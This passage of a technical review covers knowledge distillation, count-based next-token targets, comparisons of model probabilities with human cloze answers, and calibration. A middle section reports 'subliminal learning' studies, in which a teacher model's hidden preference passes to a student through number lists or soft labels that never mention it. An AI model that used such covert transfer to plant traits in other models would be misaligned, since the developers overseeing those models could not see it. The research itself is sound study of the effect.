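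Anshumann and colleagues measured both effects. When a student was trained on only the 12 most likely tokens, its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 when it was trained on full distributions. In a 300-million-parameter model, the gradient computed from the 12 most likely tokens, taken across all parameters, was 58 degrees from the full-distribution gradient. The angle was still 30 degrees with the 300 most likely tokens, but only 4 degrees with random draws that gave 12 distinct tokens.

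One remedy they tried was to give the probability left over from the truncated list to the word that actually came next in the text. With a list of the five most likely tokens, this cut the loss from 2.96 to 2.78, which is better than training on observed words alone. Spreading the leftover probability evenly over the vocabulary increased the loss. An observed word is a noisy target, but it can be any word in the vocabulary, including the rare ones that a list of likely tokens omits.

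### Teachers with no extra data or no extra size

The Samsung teacher was larger than its students and already well trained. Its soft labels therefore reflected what it had learned from its own training text, so students trained on them benefited indirectly from text outside their own training data. To measure how much soft labels help by themselves, researchers need a teacher without these advantages.

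In *Distilled Pretraining*, Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) tested distillation with a teacher that had no more training data than its students. They trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on 1 trillion tokens, then trained 1-billion-parameter students on the same tokens, with and without the teacher's probabilities. The distilled student generally did better on standard tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. The teacher was still eight times as large, so it could have learned more from the same text.

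Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, also matched the teacher's size to the student's. Both had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens from the same pool of educational web pages. Lu and Liu measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on text from that pool. Distillation lowered the student's perplexity by 1.0%, or about 0.01 nats of loss. About 10% more text would have had the same effect, judging by how fast their ordinary models improved between 50 and 80 billion tokens. Across four model sizes, an equal teacher lowered perplexity by 0.1% to 1.2%. The best teacher in the experiment, which had 8 billion parameters and trained on 80 billion tokens, lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter student's perplexity by 4.3%.

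Even this comparison probably overstates what soft labels add. The teacher and student were trained on different samples from the pool, so the soft labels still carried some information from text the student hadn't been trained on. Lu and Liu also chose the best mix of observed words and soft labels for each teacher and each type of test, which favours distillation. But the benefit was larger on text unlike the training data, with perplexity falling by 3.5% on 11 other collections of text. Weak teachers made the student worse. One of the same size, trained on only 10 billion tokens, raised the student's perplexity by 1.4%.

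Lu and Liu generally got better results from mixing soft labels with observed words than from soft labels alone. This fits the trade-off between noise and bias, since the observed words can correct the teacher's errors. Busbridge and colleagues, however, found that soft labels alone did about as well as the best mixture. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) also favours mixing, but in that line of work the teacher often generates the hard labels itself, so they can't correct its errors in the same way.

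### Better at open choices, worse at copying

Goyal and colleagues found that soft labels help more when more words could come next. After "I work at", a person might write "hospital", "gym" or "restaurant", and a soft label gives the student all of them at once. They tested this in a toy language in which each token depends only on the one before it. With a perfect teacher, the student needs to see each token only once, because the teacher supplies the probabilities of every token that can follow. Without a teacher, it needs to see each token roughly p/ε² times, where p is the number of possible continuations and ε is the allowed error. For ten continuations and an error of 0.1, that is about 1,000 times. If only one token can follow, a single observation shows which one it is, so the teacher adds nothing.

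The advantage in open contexts also appeared in whole answers. With one attempt per problem, a distilled student and an ordinary one solved about the same share of school mathematics problems. With 16 attempts, the distilled student solved 27% and the ordinary one 23%. Extra attempts help only if they differ, so this result suggests that the distilled student had kept more of the workable alternatives. Its teacher, Llama 3.1, was trained on more text than the student, but distillation also improved results with 16 attempts when both were trained on the same trillion tokens.

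A distilled student doesn't always produce more varied text. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, made a teacher more selective by exaggerating its preference for likely outputs. In a simulation with points instead of text, the student's output became much more typical of the real data, but the average log probability it gave to real data fell from −2.64 to −42.45. In small language models, they also saw quality rise and variety fall. Better-looking output therefore doesn't prove that a student has learned the distribution more accurately.

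Soft labels did worst at copying from the context. If a contract introduces "Ms Okafor", the next word after a later "Ms" is probably "Okafor" again. Transformers handle such cases partly with induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In such cases, the observed word is already an exact target. If an imperfect teacher gives "Okafor" a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest over other names, a student that matches it perfectly has an unnecessary loss of 0.05 nats.

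Goyal and colleagues used three kinds of test that require taking information from the context. The distilled student's advantage shrank as its training data grew towards the trillion tokens that the teacher had been trained on. At a trillion tokens, the student had fallen behind at finding a fact buried in a long text and at answering from a passage that contradicts common knowledge, but it remained ahead on ordinary reading comprehension. They then dropped the soft labels at the 15% of positions where the teacher was most certain and used only the observed word there. This recovered part of the lost performance on the two tests where the student had fallen behind, without lowering its scores on standard tests. Doing the same at 30% of positions did not improve copying from the context any further, and it lowered the standard scores.

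### Equal data or equal computing power

Busbridge and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about distillation when they took computing power into account. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted a formula for the loss of a distilled student. According to their results, distillation can't reach a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data or computing power. It is more efficient up to a limit that grows with the student's size, but only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. If someone has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is the better use of the computing power. Goyal and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues also found no advantage for distillation at equal computing power.

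Goyal and colleagues object that this comparison doesn't fit how developers work. Developers can save the teacher's probabilities while training the teacher, or compute them later on cheaper machines, and they may run out of good text before they run out of computing power. This is a sound argument for distillation, and it doesn't contradict Busbridge and colleagues. A less noisy target lets the student model learn more from each token, which helps when text is scarce, but developers with plenty of text can get the same benefit by training on more of it.

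The result for plentiful data matters more for judging what single words convey. If one-word targets permanently hid part of the distribution, a student with a good teacher should keep its lead over one trained on single words, however long both trained. Busbridge and colleagues found no such lasting lead in loss, and the small Samsung students reached equal loss at 100 billion tokens. Still, the conclusion about unlimited data rests partly on a fitted formula, and students with equal average loss can differ on particular tasks, as the Samsung students still did in their test scores.

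### Counting next words in the corpus itself

Another way to reduce the noise needs no teacher. It is close to what Ruan and colleagues proposed: the targets are next-word frequencies counted from the training text. (Asking several people to continue the same context also gives several words per target, but such data belong with the cloze comparisons in the next section.)

Sathe and Sarawagi (2024), in *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions*, tried this with contexts of up to eight tokens. They split the training text into sequences and used counted frequencies as targets for the first eight positions of each sequence and observed words as targets for the rest. Storing every count takes a lot of memory, so they designed a compact version that keeps only the eight most frequent continuations. Unlike the truncated lists in the Samsung experiments,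 this version adds the observed word when it is not on the list and adjusts the weights so that the targets stay close to the full counts on average.

A small GPT-2 model trained with this compact version reached a perplexity of 20.7 on Wikipedia text, compared with 24.3 for ordinary training. Models trained on counts matched the ordinary model in about half as many steps. The counts applied to just the first eight positions, but predictions improved throughout sequences of 256 tokens, which is further evidence that what a model learns in one context improves its predictions in others. The results also show that ordinary training for a limited time doesn't extract everything that even simple counts contain.

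The benefit varied a lot between models. Sathe and Sarawagi suspect that the large gain for GPT-2 partly reflects a peculiarity of that model. Perplexity fell by only 4% and 5% for two models from another family, OPT. The OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters gained slightly more than the one with 125 million, although Sathe and Sarawagi conclude that small models benefit most. In a longer run with a third small model, the advantage went from 2.5 to 2.3 points of perplexity over the last 20,000 steps, so it was shrinking slowly, if at all.

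Counting reduces noise only where text repeats itself. When Sathe and Sarawagi divided the corpus into many small parts and counted each separately, the counts became so sparse that they made the model overconfident and raised its perplexity. Longer contexts also make the counts sparser.

### What sampled text can reveal about its source

If single words can convey a distribution, text sampled from a model might pass on properties of the model that no reader would notice in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student model on these lists, which never mention cats. After training, the student is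 more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Instructing or training the teacher to favour cats slightly changes its other outputs too, including its choice of numbers. The student can most easily reproduce those numbers by changing in the same direction as the teacher, which also moves it towards favouring cats. The researchers found no transfer between models with independent starting parameters.

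Skills can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that could count the letters in a word with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to general instructions. A copy of the original model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far below the teacher. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, no better than a comparison student's 9.3%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that a liking for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families.

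A student model can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its starting parameters, but sharing them helps greatly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small base models on number lists and compared them with control students whose teachers had no preference. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting parameters and order of training data, only 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Tang and colleagues also found weak transfer between Pythia and OLMo. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often required so much training on numbers that the students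 got worse at ordinary text.

In one of their experiments, they counted how often each number came first in the teacher's 10,000 lists, then made artificial lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. The artificial lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. The students saw one number at a time, but they learned the shape of the frequency distribution well enough for it to change their other answers. In earlier experiments on larger assistant models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers probably matters more in some models than in others.

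Soft labels pass on such preferences with less training. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary documents, removed any mention of the animal, and trained the students on the teacher's probabilities for every next token. The preference transferred between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. At each position, the teacher gave the animal's name a slightly too high probability, and the student was trained on that probability even though the word never appeared in the text. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

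Some details of subliminal learning are still in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all the parameters of a Pythia model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual tests can't show whether a student acquires the teacher's liking for owls or only a tendency to mention them. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), related traits can also become more likely in the student.

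None of these experiments used human authors, and the mechanism gives little reason to expect a base model to absorb the hidden traits of the people who wrote its training text. A person who loves owls may have favourite numbers, but people don't share parameters with a language model, so learning those numbers wouldn't by itself push the model towards owls. The experiments also train a student on thousands of outputs from one teacher with one exaggerated trait, while a pretraining corpus mixes the work of millions of people. Some doubt remains because traits transferred weakly between unrelated models, which may have learned similar associations from human text. If owl lovers wrote certain numbers more often, a model could learn that connection from documents that contain both, and the numbers would then be ordinary evidence about the writer.

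## How to compare a model's next-word probabilities with people's

The answers to a cloze test form a rough next-word distribution, in which each word's probability is the share of people who supplied it. Researchers can compare this distribution with a model's if they allow for small samples and for the difference between guessing and writing.

### Turning answers and tokens into a distance

Most comparisons use one of two collections of people's next-word guesses. Steven Luke and Kiel Christianson published the first, the Provo Corpus, in 2018. It has 55 English passages of about 50 words each from news, fiction and science. Participants saw a passage up to some point and typed the word they thought would come next. In *Cloze Distillation*, Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy (2020) count an average of 40 answers and 15 different words per context. Peelle and colleagues published the other collection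 in 2020, with at least 100 answers for each of 3,085 short unfinished sentences.

Models predict tokens, which can be parts of words, so their predictions have to be converted into word probabilities before they can be compared with people's answers. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) have the model continue each context many times, join the tokens into words, and count how often each word comes first. Another method is to multiply token probabilities, so that the probability of "carpet" is that of "car" times that of "pet" after "car". Nair and Oh point out that the probability of the token "car" also covers "carpet" and "cargo", so the calculation for the word "car" has to include the probability that the word ends there.

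Ilia and Aziz then compute the total variation distance between people's distribution p and the model's distribution q:

½ Σ |p(w) − q(w)|,

where the sum runs over every word that appears in either. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no word in common. Suppose 40 people continue "She takes her coffee with", and a model gives the probabilities in the last column.

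| Next word | All 40 people | One group of 20 | The other 20 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| sugar | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| cream | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| honey | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

The differences between the 40 people's answers and the model's probabilities add up to 0.80, and the distance is half that, 0.40. Matching people's answers would mean moving 40% of the model's probability to other words.

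That figure is hard to judge on its own, because 40 answers are a small sample. Researchers split the answers at random into two groups and measure the distance between them. Here it is 0.20, although all the answers come from the same population. Sampling noise grows quickly as more words become plausible. If 50 words were equally likely, two groups of 20 people would typically be about 0.7 apart, and even a model with exactly the right probabilities would be about 0.67 from either group. Sampling alone can therefore produce a large distance, so a model's distance means little without the distance between groups of people for the same contexts.

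### GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT

Ilia and Aziz made this comparison on Provo's 2,687 contexts. Two halves of the human answers were 0.42 apart on average. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was 0.64 away from people. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with more than a thousand times as many parameters, was only slightly closer, at 0.61. ChatGPT was 0.76 away when they asked it for one word 40 separate times, because its answers hardly varied, and 0.82 away when they asked for 40 words at once. To interpret GPT-2's figure, they replaced some of its distributions with human ones, and had to replace about 60% before the distances looked like those between people.

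The human benchmark of 0.42 is lenient because it compares two halves of the answers, and each half is a noisy sample. Ilia and Aziz drew 1,000 words per context from GPT-2, enough to estimate its probabilities fairly well. A perfect model sampled the same way would probably score below 0.42, so GPT-2 is further from the best possible result than the gap of 0.22 suggests. For BLOOM and ChatGPT, they drew only 40 words per context and used 669 and 500 contexts, respectively. The extra noise may hide some of BLOOM's advantage over GPT-2.

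Several simple explanations for the gap failed. Training GPT-2 further on some of the Provo passages, as ordinary text, left its distance at 0.66, so unfamiliar subject matter is probably not the cause. Making its likely words even likelier reduced the distance only to 0.61. The gap also remained when Ilia and Aziz compared parts of speech or groups of words with similar meanings, so GPT-2 wasn't just predicting synonyms of people's answers.

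GPT-2's next-word probabilities were close to people's where nearly everyone gave the same word, and further from them the more people's answers varied. Ilia and Aziz conclude that GPT-2 struggles where many continuations are plausible. Some of this pattern would appear with any model, because sampling noise also increases the distance between the two sets of probabilities when many words fit.

GPT-2 did better when Ilia and Aziz compared its confidence in its top word with how often that word came next in the passage. The two differed by 2 percentage points on average, while the difference for people's most common answer was 14 points. Ilia and Aziz take this as proof that the usual calibration measure is unreliable when several words are plausible, because GPT-2 scores better on it than people do. The measure is narrow because it covers only the top word, but it does show that GPT-2's confidence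 in that word was about right for written text, which is what the model learned to predict.

### Sentences without a last word

Jacobs and Grobol compared the Pythia models' next-word probabilities with the answers that Peelle and colleagues collected from people completing sentences. Psychologists wrote the sentences for experiments, so Pythia's training text is unlikely to contain them. The largest model tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, matched people best, with a correlation of 0.49 between its probabilities and the share of people who gave each answer. Larger models generally ranked the answers more like people did, and removing duplicate documents from the training text also improved the match. Longer training brought smaller and smaller gains, and the match got worse towards the end.

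Small models seem to rely more on common phrases than large ones do. Jacobs and Grobol counted five-word sequences in Wikipedia and found that predictions from these counts had a correlation of 0.57 with those of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 0.44 with those of the largest Pythia model. The correlation with people's answers was 0.18. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's favourites were "hive", "swarm" and "bee". The smaller model's top prediction was "lot", according to an earlier version of the study by Jacobs and colleagues. The larger model's top predictions were "swarm" and "bee", followed by "h" and "was", which are probably the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp".

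A model's probabilities can correlate perfectly with people's and still be much lower, as they would be if the model gave every answer a third of people's share. Pythia had a shortfall of this kind, giving a probability of about 0.25 to words that 75% of people supply, though it matched people better on words that nearly everyone or almost no one gave. Jacobs and Grobol's use of the probability of each answer's first token can't explain the shortfall, because that probability should be at least as high as the whole word's.

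The instructions may explain some of the mismatch. *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?* (Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle, 2026) describes the participants' task as supplying the last word of the sentence. The model had no such instruction. For example, a 160-million-parameter Pythia model had "new" among its top five predictions after "encountering a". That is a reasonable next word, since a writer might continue with "new hive", but it can't end the sentence, so any probability the model gives it counts as a mismatch.

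Jacobs and Grobol also rescaled the model's probabilities for the words people supplied so that they added up to one. Most of these words still got less than their human share, while the most popular ones got, if anything, slightly more. Since the totals are now equal, these differences come from how the model spreads its probability among the same answers, not from a general shortfall. The limited number of people sampled also contributes, because a word that one person in 100 happens to suggest gets a human share of 1% even if its true probability is much lower.

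Several models show this mismatch. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, used the same sentences and found a correlation of 0.92 between the probabilities of GPT-2 and a similarly small Pythia model, which learned from different text. The highest correlation between any of their models and people was 0.45. Either the models share a weakness, or they have learned something about written text that people's guesses don't reflect.

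### Guessing a word and writing one

Smith and Levy used no language model when they compared students' guesses about the next word with the words people write. On the web, "role" follows "He played a key" 94% of the time, but only 42% of the students guessed it. After "The time needed to", writers used "complete" 41% of the time and "finish" 0.3%, while the students chose "complete" 7% of the time and "finish" 10%. After "a cup of", writers mentioned coffee and tea about equally often, but the students chose tea twice as often as coffee.

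We can calculate a minimum distance between web usage and the students' guesses from the published shares. For the six openings that Smith and Levy give as examples, it ranges from 0.20 to 0.58. A model that reproduced web usage perfectly would be at least that far from the students. These six are illustrations rather than a random sample, but the gap is also clear across all 300 openings, where the correlation between the students' answers and usage was 0.52 for web text and 0.59 for books. Those correlations are not much higher than the one between Pythia and people, although Smith and Levy used different sentences and compared logarithms of probabilities.

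People's guesses are therefore a poor standard for deciding whether a model has learned the distribution of text. But the difference between guessing and writing doesn't explain every mismatch. The students spread their answers more widely than writers do, especially when one continuation is strongly favoured, so a model that matched text should give the most likely words more probability than people do. Pythia does so slightly after rescaling. Before rescaling, it gives those words less probability than people do, because it gives so much to words that no participant supplied. A writer might use some of these, like "new", but others may be mistakes. Counting how often each word follows the same sentence opening in real text would show which are mistakes, but sentences written for an experiment seldom occur anywhere else.

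A good model may also draw on facts that the participants never learned. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that stronger models predict less like people because they retain more facts and more of the preceding text. For example, a model trained on text that gives Elvis Presley's birthplace can predict "Tupelo" where readers who never learned it can't. In one passage, Llama 3 gave high probabilities to the names of several astronomers, including the correct one, Carrington. Oh and Linzen compare this with the guesses of 41 people to show how many more facts the model draws on than an average reader.

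Much of their evidence comes from reading times, since people read more slowly when a word surprises them. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Later studies with stronger models found that the models that predicted text better predicted reading times worse. The later results are consistent with the finding that larger Pythia models gave more human-like answers, because Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards, and completing a sentence about a man who hates bees requires few facts.

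### Training on people's answers

Ilia and Aziz suspected that models fail to reproduce the variety in people's answers because training seldom shows them several continuations of the same context. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) tested this in *Learning to vary* by training two models on the Provo answers. They trained GPT-2 on the share of people who gave each word. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, an assistant model with about 7 billion parameters, they repeated each context once for each person's answer, so each training target was still a single word. They then measured how far the models' predictions were from people's answers on passages not used in training.

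| Further training on Provo | GPT-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The word in the original passage | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| People's most common answer | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All of people's answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Distance between two groups of people | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on the original passages changed little, while training on all the answers helped both models, Mistral far more than GPT-2. Training on only the most common answer for each context produced about nine tenths of GPT-2's improvement and four fifths of Mistral's, so the improvement is not strong evidence that the models had lacked exposure to variety. Both training sets that helped consisted of people's guesses, whereas the words in the original passages came from writers. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning how people guess, including their preference for familiar words.

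Groot and colleagues offer another explanation. The most common answer summarises about 40 responses, so it is a more informative target than the one word in the passage. Both explanations are plausible, and the results in the table can't distinguish between them.

They also trained GPT-2 on 1, 2, 4, 16 or 32 randomly chosen answers per context. The distance fell as the number of answers rose, but levelled off at about 16, and using 32 or all of them made little further difference. The improvement could come from the variety of answers or from the amount of data, since 16 answers per context also give the model 16 times as many examples of human guesses as one does. A fairer test of variety would compare 16 answers to one context with single answers to 16 different contexts. If models pool evidence across similar contexts, as they do in pretraining, the single answers might teach them just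 as much.

After training on all the answers, GPT-2 came closer to people even though its predictions became slightly more concentrated, which is a further reason to doubt that it had lacked variety. Mistral's predictions became much more varied, and it produced more of the words that people had suggested. Mistral had already been through post-training, which can push probability towards a single answer, so it may have improved so much partly because it regained variety that the base model once had.

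Groot and colleagues turned 55 factual questions into sentences for the models to complete. The training lowered Mistral's share of correct answers from 59% to 13%. Training on the original passages alone lowered it to 23%, so the variety of the answers used in training can't explain most of the drop. GPT-2 got 3% right before training and 4% afterwards.

The idea of training on cloze answers goes back to Eisape and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network on a mixture of people's answers and the real next words in Provo. The network's KL divergence from people's answers in new passages fell from 3.8 to 3.6. Giving people's answers 65% of the weight worked best. Using only their answers worked less well, which suggests that the real words contained useful information that the guesses lacked. Eisape and colleagues also compared five existing models and found that those that predicted Provo's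 text better came closer to people's answers. GPT-2's divergence was 2.3, compared with 3.9 for a model based on counts of five-word sequences.

### What small samples miss

A word with a true probability of 1% will be missing from a sample of 40 answers two times out of three. To find out how many answers researchers need, Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues shuffled the answers to each sentence 1,000 times and tracked the estimated entropy as they added answers one by one. They called the estimate stable once each new answer changed the average by less than 0.005 bits. In English, 90% of sentences reached this point within 81 answers, and in German within 111. Very predictable sentences needed as few as 20 answers, while open-ended ones needed many more.

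By this standard, Provo has too few answers for its more open contexts. The standard is also rather loose, because if the entropy kept rising by 0.004 bits per answer, another 100 answers would add 0.4 bits. Two distributions can also have the same entropy while favouring entirely different words.

Nair and Oh tested whether the detail missing from cloze answers helps predict reading times. GPT-2's probabilities predicted reading times better than cloze answers did on four of six measures. For each context, they then drew only as many words from GPT-2 as there were human answers, about 40 to 90, and estimated its probabilities from those samples. With these estimates, GPT-2 lost its overall advantage. This suggests that readers have more detailed expectations than cloze answers record, and that some of the apparent difference between people and models comes from the size of the human sample.

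GPT-2's probabilities also predicted reading times less well when Nair and Oh gave words with similar meanings the same probability, or ruled out uncommon words. It is less clear that readers make these distinctions the way the model does. Nair and Oh warn that a model's probabilities could match reading times for reasons unrelated to human prediction.

More participants would help with moderately rare words, but Oh and Linzen estimate that reliably comparing two very rare ones would take many millions of people. Even with a larger sample, the task would still measure how people guess the next word rather than how they write. Nair and Oh suggest adding a time limit, which should bring the answers closer to what people expect while reading.

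### Newer base models

No one seems to have published a cloze comparison for a base model released in 2025 or 2026. New comparisons still use older models. In July 2026, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used GPT-2, a small Pythia model and RoBERTa, which learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. They chose models of this size partly because earlier work had found that GPT-2 matches measures of reading effort best. *Correlating Language Model Surprisal With Cloze and Plausibility* (2026) introduces a set of 660 sentence pairs but also concentrates on small models.

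Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues tested several models, including the stronger GPT-4o from OpenAI, whose entropies were closest to people's. But GPT-4o is an assistant, and they instructed it to imitate 100 people of different ages and backgrounds. The match depended heavily on the prompt's wording and on whether they used the model's probabilities directly or sampled its answers. The match is therefore weak evidence of what pretraining alone teaches.

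A current base model's next-word probabilities might be closer to people's than Pythia's are, because it makes fewer mistakes, or further away, as Oh and Linzen's argument implies. To tell whether a greater distance was a failure, researchers would need to compare the model's probabilities with both people's guesses and writers' actual word choices in the same contexts. Those contexts would have to occur often enough in recent writing for researchers to count which words follow.

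## How to check probabilities over whole answers, long passages and rare text

Counting which words follow a context works only if the context recurs, and whole answers and passages seldom recur word for word. Predicting single tokens well on average doesn't guarantee good probabilities for whole answers or passages. A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability that it answers Paris is the sum of the probabilities of all such phrasings, and the probability of each phrasing is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In the longest phrasing, only the last word depends on knowing the answer. A model could predict the other words well and the city badly, with little effect on its average loss.

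Long passages add another difficulty because the model is trained to predict each token from text that a person wrote, but when it generates a passage, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Rare text needs a separate check because it contributes so little to the average loss.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the model's top answer. In each bin, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose a model makes 100 next-word predictions:

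| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Share correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.06. Without bins it would appear to be only 0.02, because the average confidence is 0.66 and the overall share correct is 0.64.

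Calibration error counts every prediction as either right or wrong. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues that it therefore doesn't apply to questions on which people disagree. Suppose 60% of people choose one answer to each question, 40% choose another, and the dataset records the majority's choice as correct. A model that gives the majority answer a probability of 0.6 matches people exactly. But its top answer is always marked correct, so its calibration error is 0.4, and it could reach zero only by giving that answer a probability of 1.

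In next-word prediction, the recorded word is one author's choice rather than a majority vote, so a perfect model has a calibration error of zero. But bad models can score zero too. The measure uses only the top word's probability, so if "milk" follows "She takes her coffee with" 60% of the time, a model that gives "milk" 0.6 and "gravel" 0.4 has no calibration error. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If the true probabilities of a model's top word are 0.9 and 0.3 in two equally common contexts, a model that gives it 0.6 in both is calibrated on average.

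A word can be a good choice and still have a low probability if many other words would also fit. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) describes a context where the plausible next tokens have an entropy of 3.97 nats, the same as an even choice among 53 tokens, each with a probability below 2%. The paper proposes rescaling a token's probability by the number of plausible alternatives. After rescaling, "airplane" scores 0.58 in a negative sentence where it fits and 0.001 in the affirmative version where it doesn't.

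### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Even when a question has only one right answer, a model can phrase that answer in several ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 0.7. The model is calibrated by meaning if the largest group's share matches how often that group is right. For example, among all questions where the largest group has a share of 0.7, that group should be right 70% of the time.

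They ran more than 650 such experiments at Apple, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after reasoning step by step. A program extracted the result from short mathematical answers. A second language model did this for the other short answers and for full sentences, and it also judged which factual answers meant the same thing.

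Pretraining does not directly train models to be calibrated by meaning, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain why they might be anyway. Suppose that on many questions a model gives a total probability of 0.7 to its largest group of answers with the same meaning, but that group is right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its loss by making every phrasing in the group a little less probable. Moving the total from 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the loss by 0.6 × log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023 nats per answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated by meaning exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

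A language model can make such an adjustment only one token at a time, starting with the first, so before it writes anything it has to predict how its answers would divide among the possible meanings. It doesn't need to identify the correct one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model needs only a small extra circuit to make the adjustment if it can keep track, as it writes, of the share of answers that would have the most common meaning. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn.

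The theory leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training that rewards good answers can make them miscalibrated, because it no longer minimises cross-entropy. Step-by-step reasoning can do the same, because a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its final answer at the start. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that others had made versions of these predictions, and present the one explanation for all three as their contribution.

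Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, and calibration was unrelated to accuracy. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 answers. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

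Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. The models were worst calibrated in the settings where this prediction was hardest to learn, mainly step-by-step reasoning.

These results are good evidence that training on single tokens can produce sound probabilities for meanings, even though no individual token target contains a meaning. They are far from showing that a model has learned the whole distribution of answers. The test covers only the most common answer and averages over many questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues think it is too much to expect all the answer probabilities to be calibrated at once. On factual questions, a spread of answers also reflects the model's uncertainty more than differences among writers, since nearly everyone who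 names the capital of France writes "Paris". Calibration also doesn't make a model truthful. According to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), models that predict text well should still generate some falsehoods.

### What post-training does to calibration

The clearest comparison in the Apple study is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained further on example answers, still with cross-entropy, were fairly well calibrated. A third version was also trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and its calibration was much worse. This suggests that the change of objective, rather than instruction training itself, worsened calibration, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

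*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models from five developers on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not that letter was correct. Expected calibration error can hide this problem, because a model that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time has an error of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

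Among models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all their probability on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept theirs spread out and were calibrated about as well as their base models, or better. Müller and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options in their reasoning, whereas the other two chose one early. They suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not disclosed enough to test it.

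Müller and colleagues also sampled ten long answers per prompt from post-trained models and measured how often the answers agreed. Agreement was a reliable guide to correctness even after long reasoning, which seems to contradict the Apple results. Part of the difference may come from their measure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. A model whose accuracy is always 20 points below its confidence has a perfect correlation but a calibration error of 0.2. However, their plots of confidence against accuracy also look well aligned, so the measure may not explain everything. Another possible reason is that they had models judge each multiple-choice option separately instead of answering freely. The Apple theory allows for calibration in these models but gives no reason to expect it.

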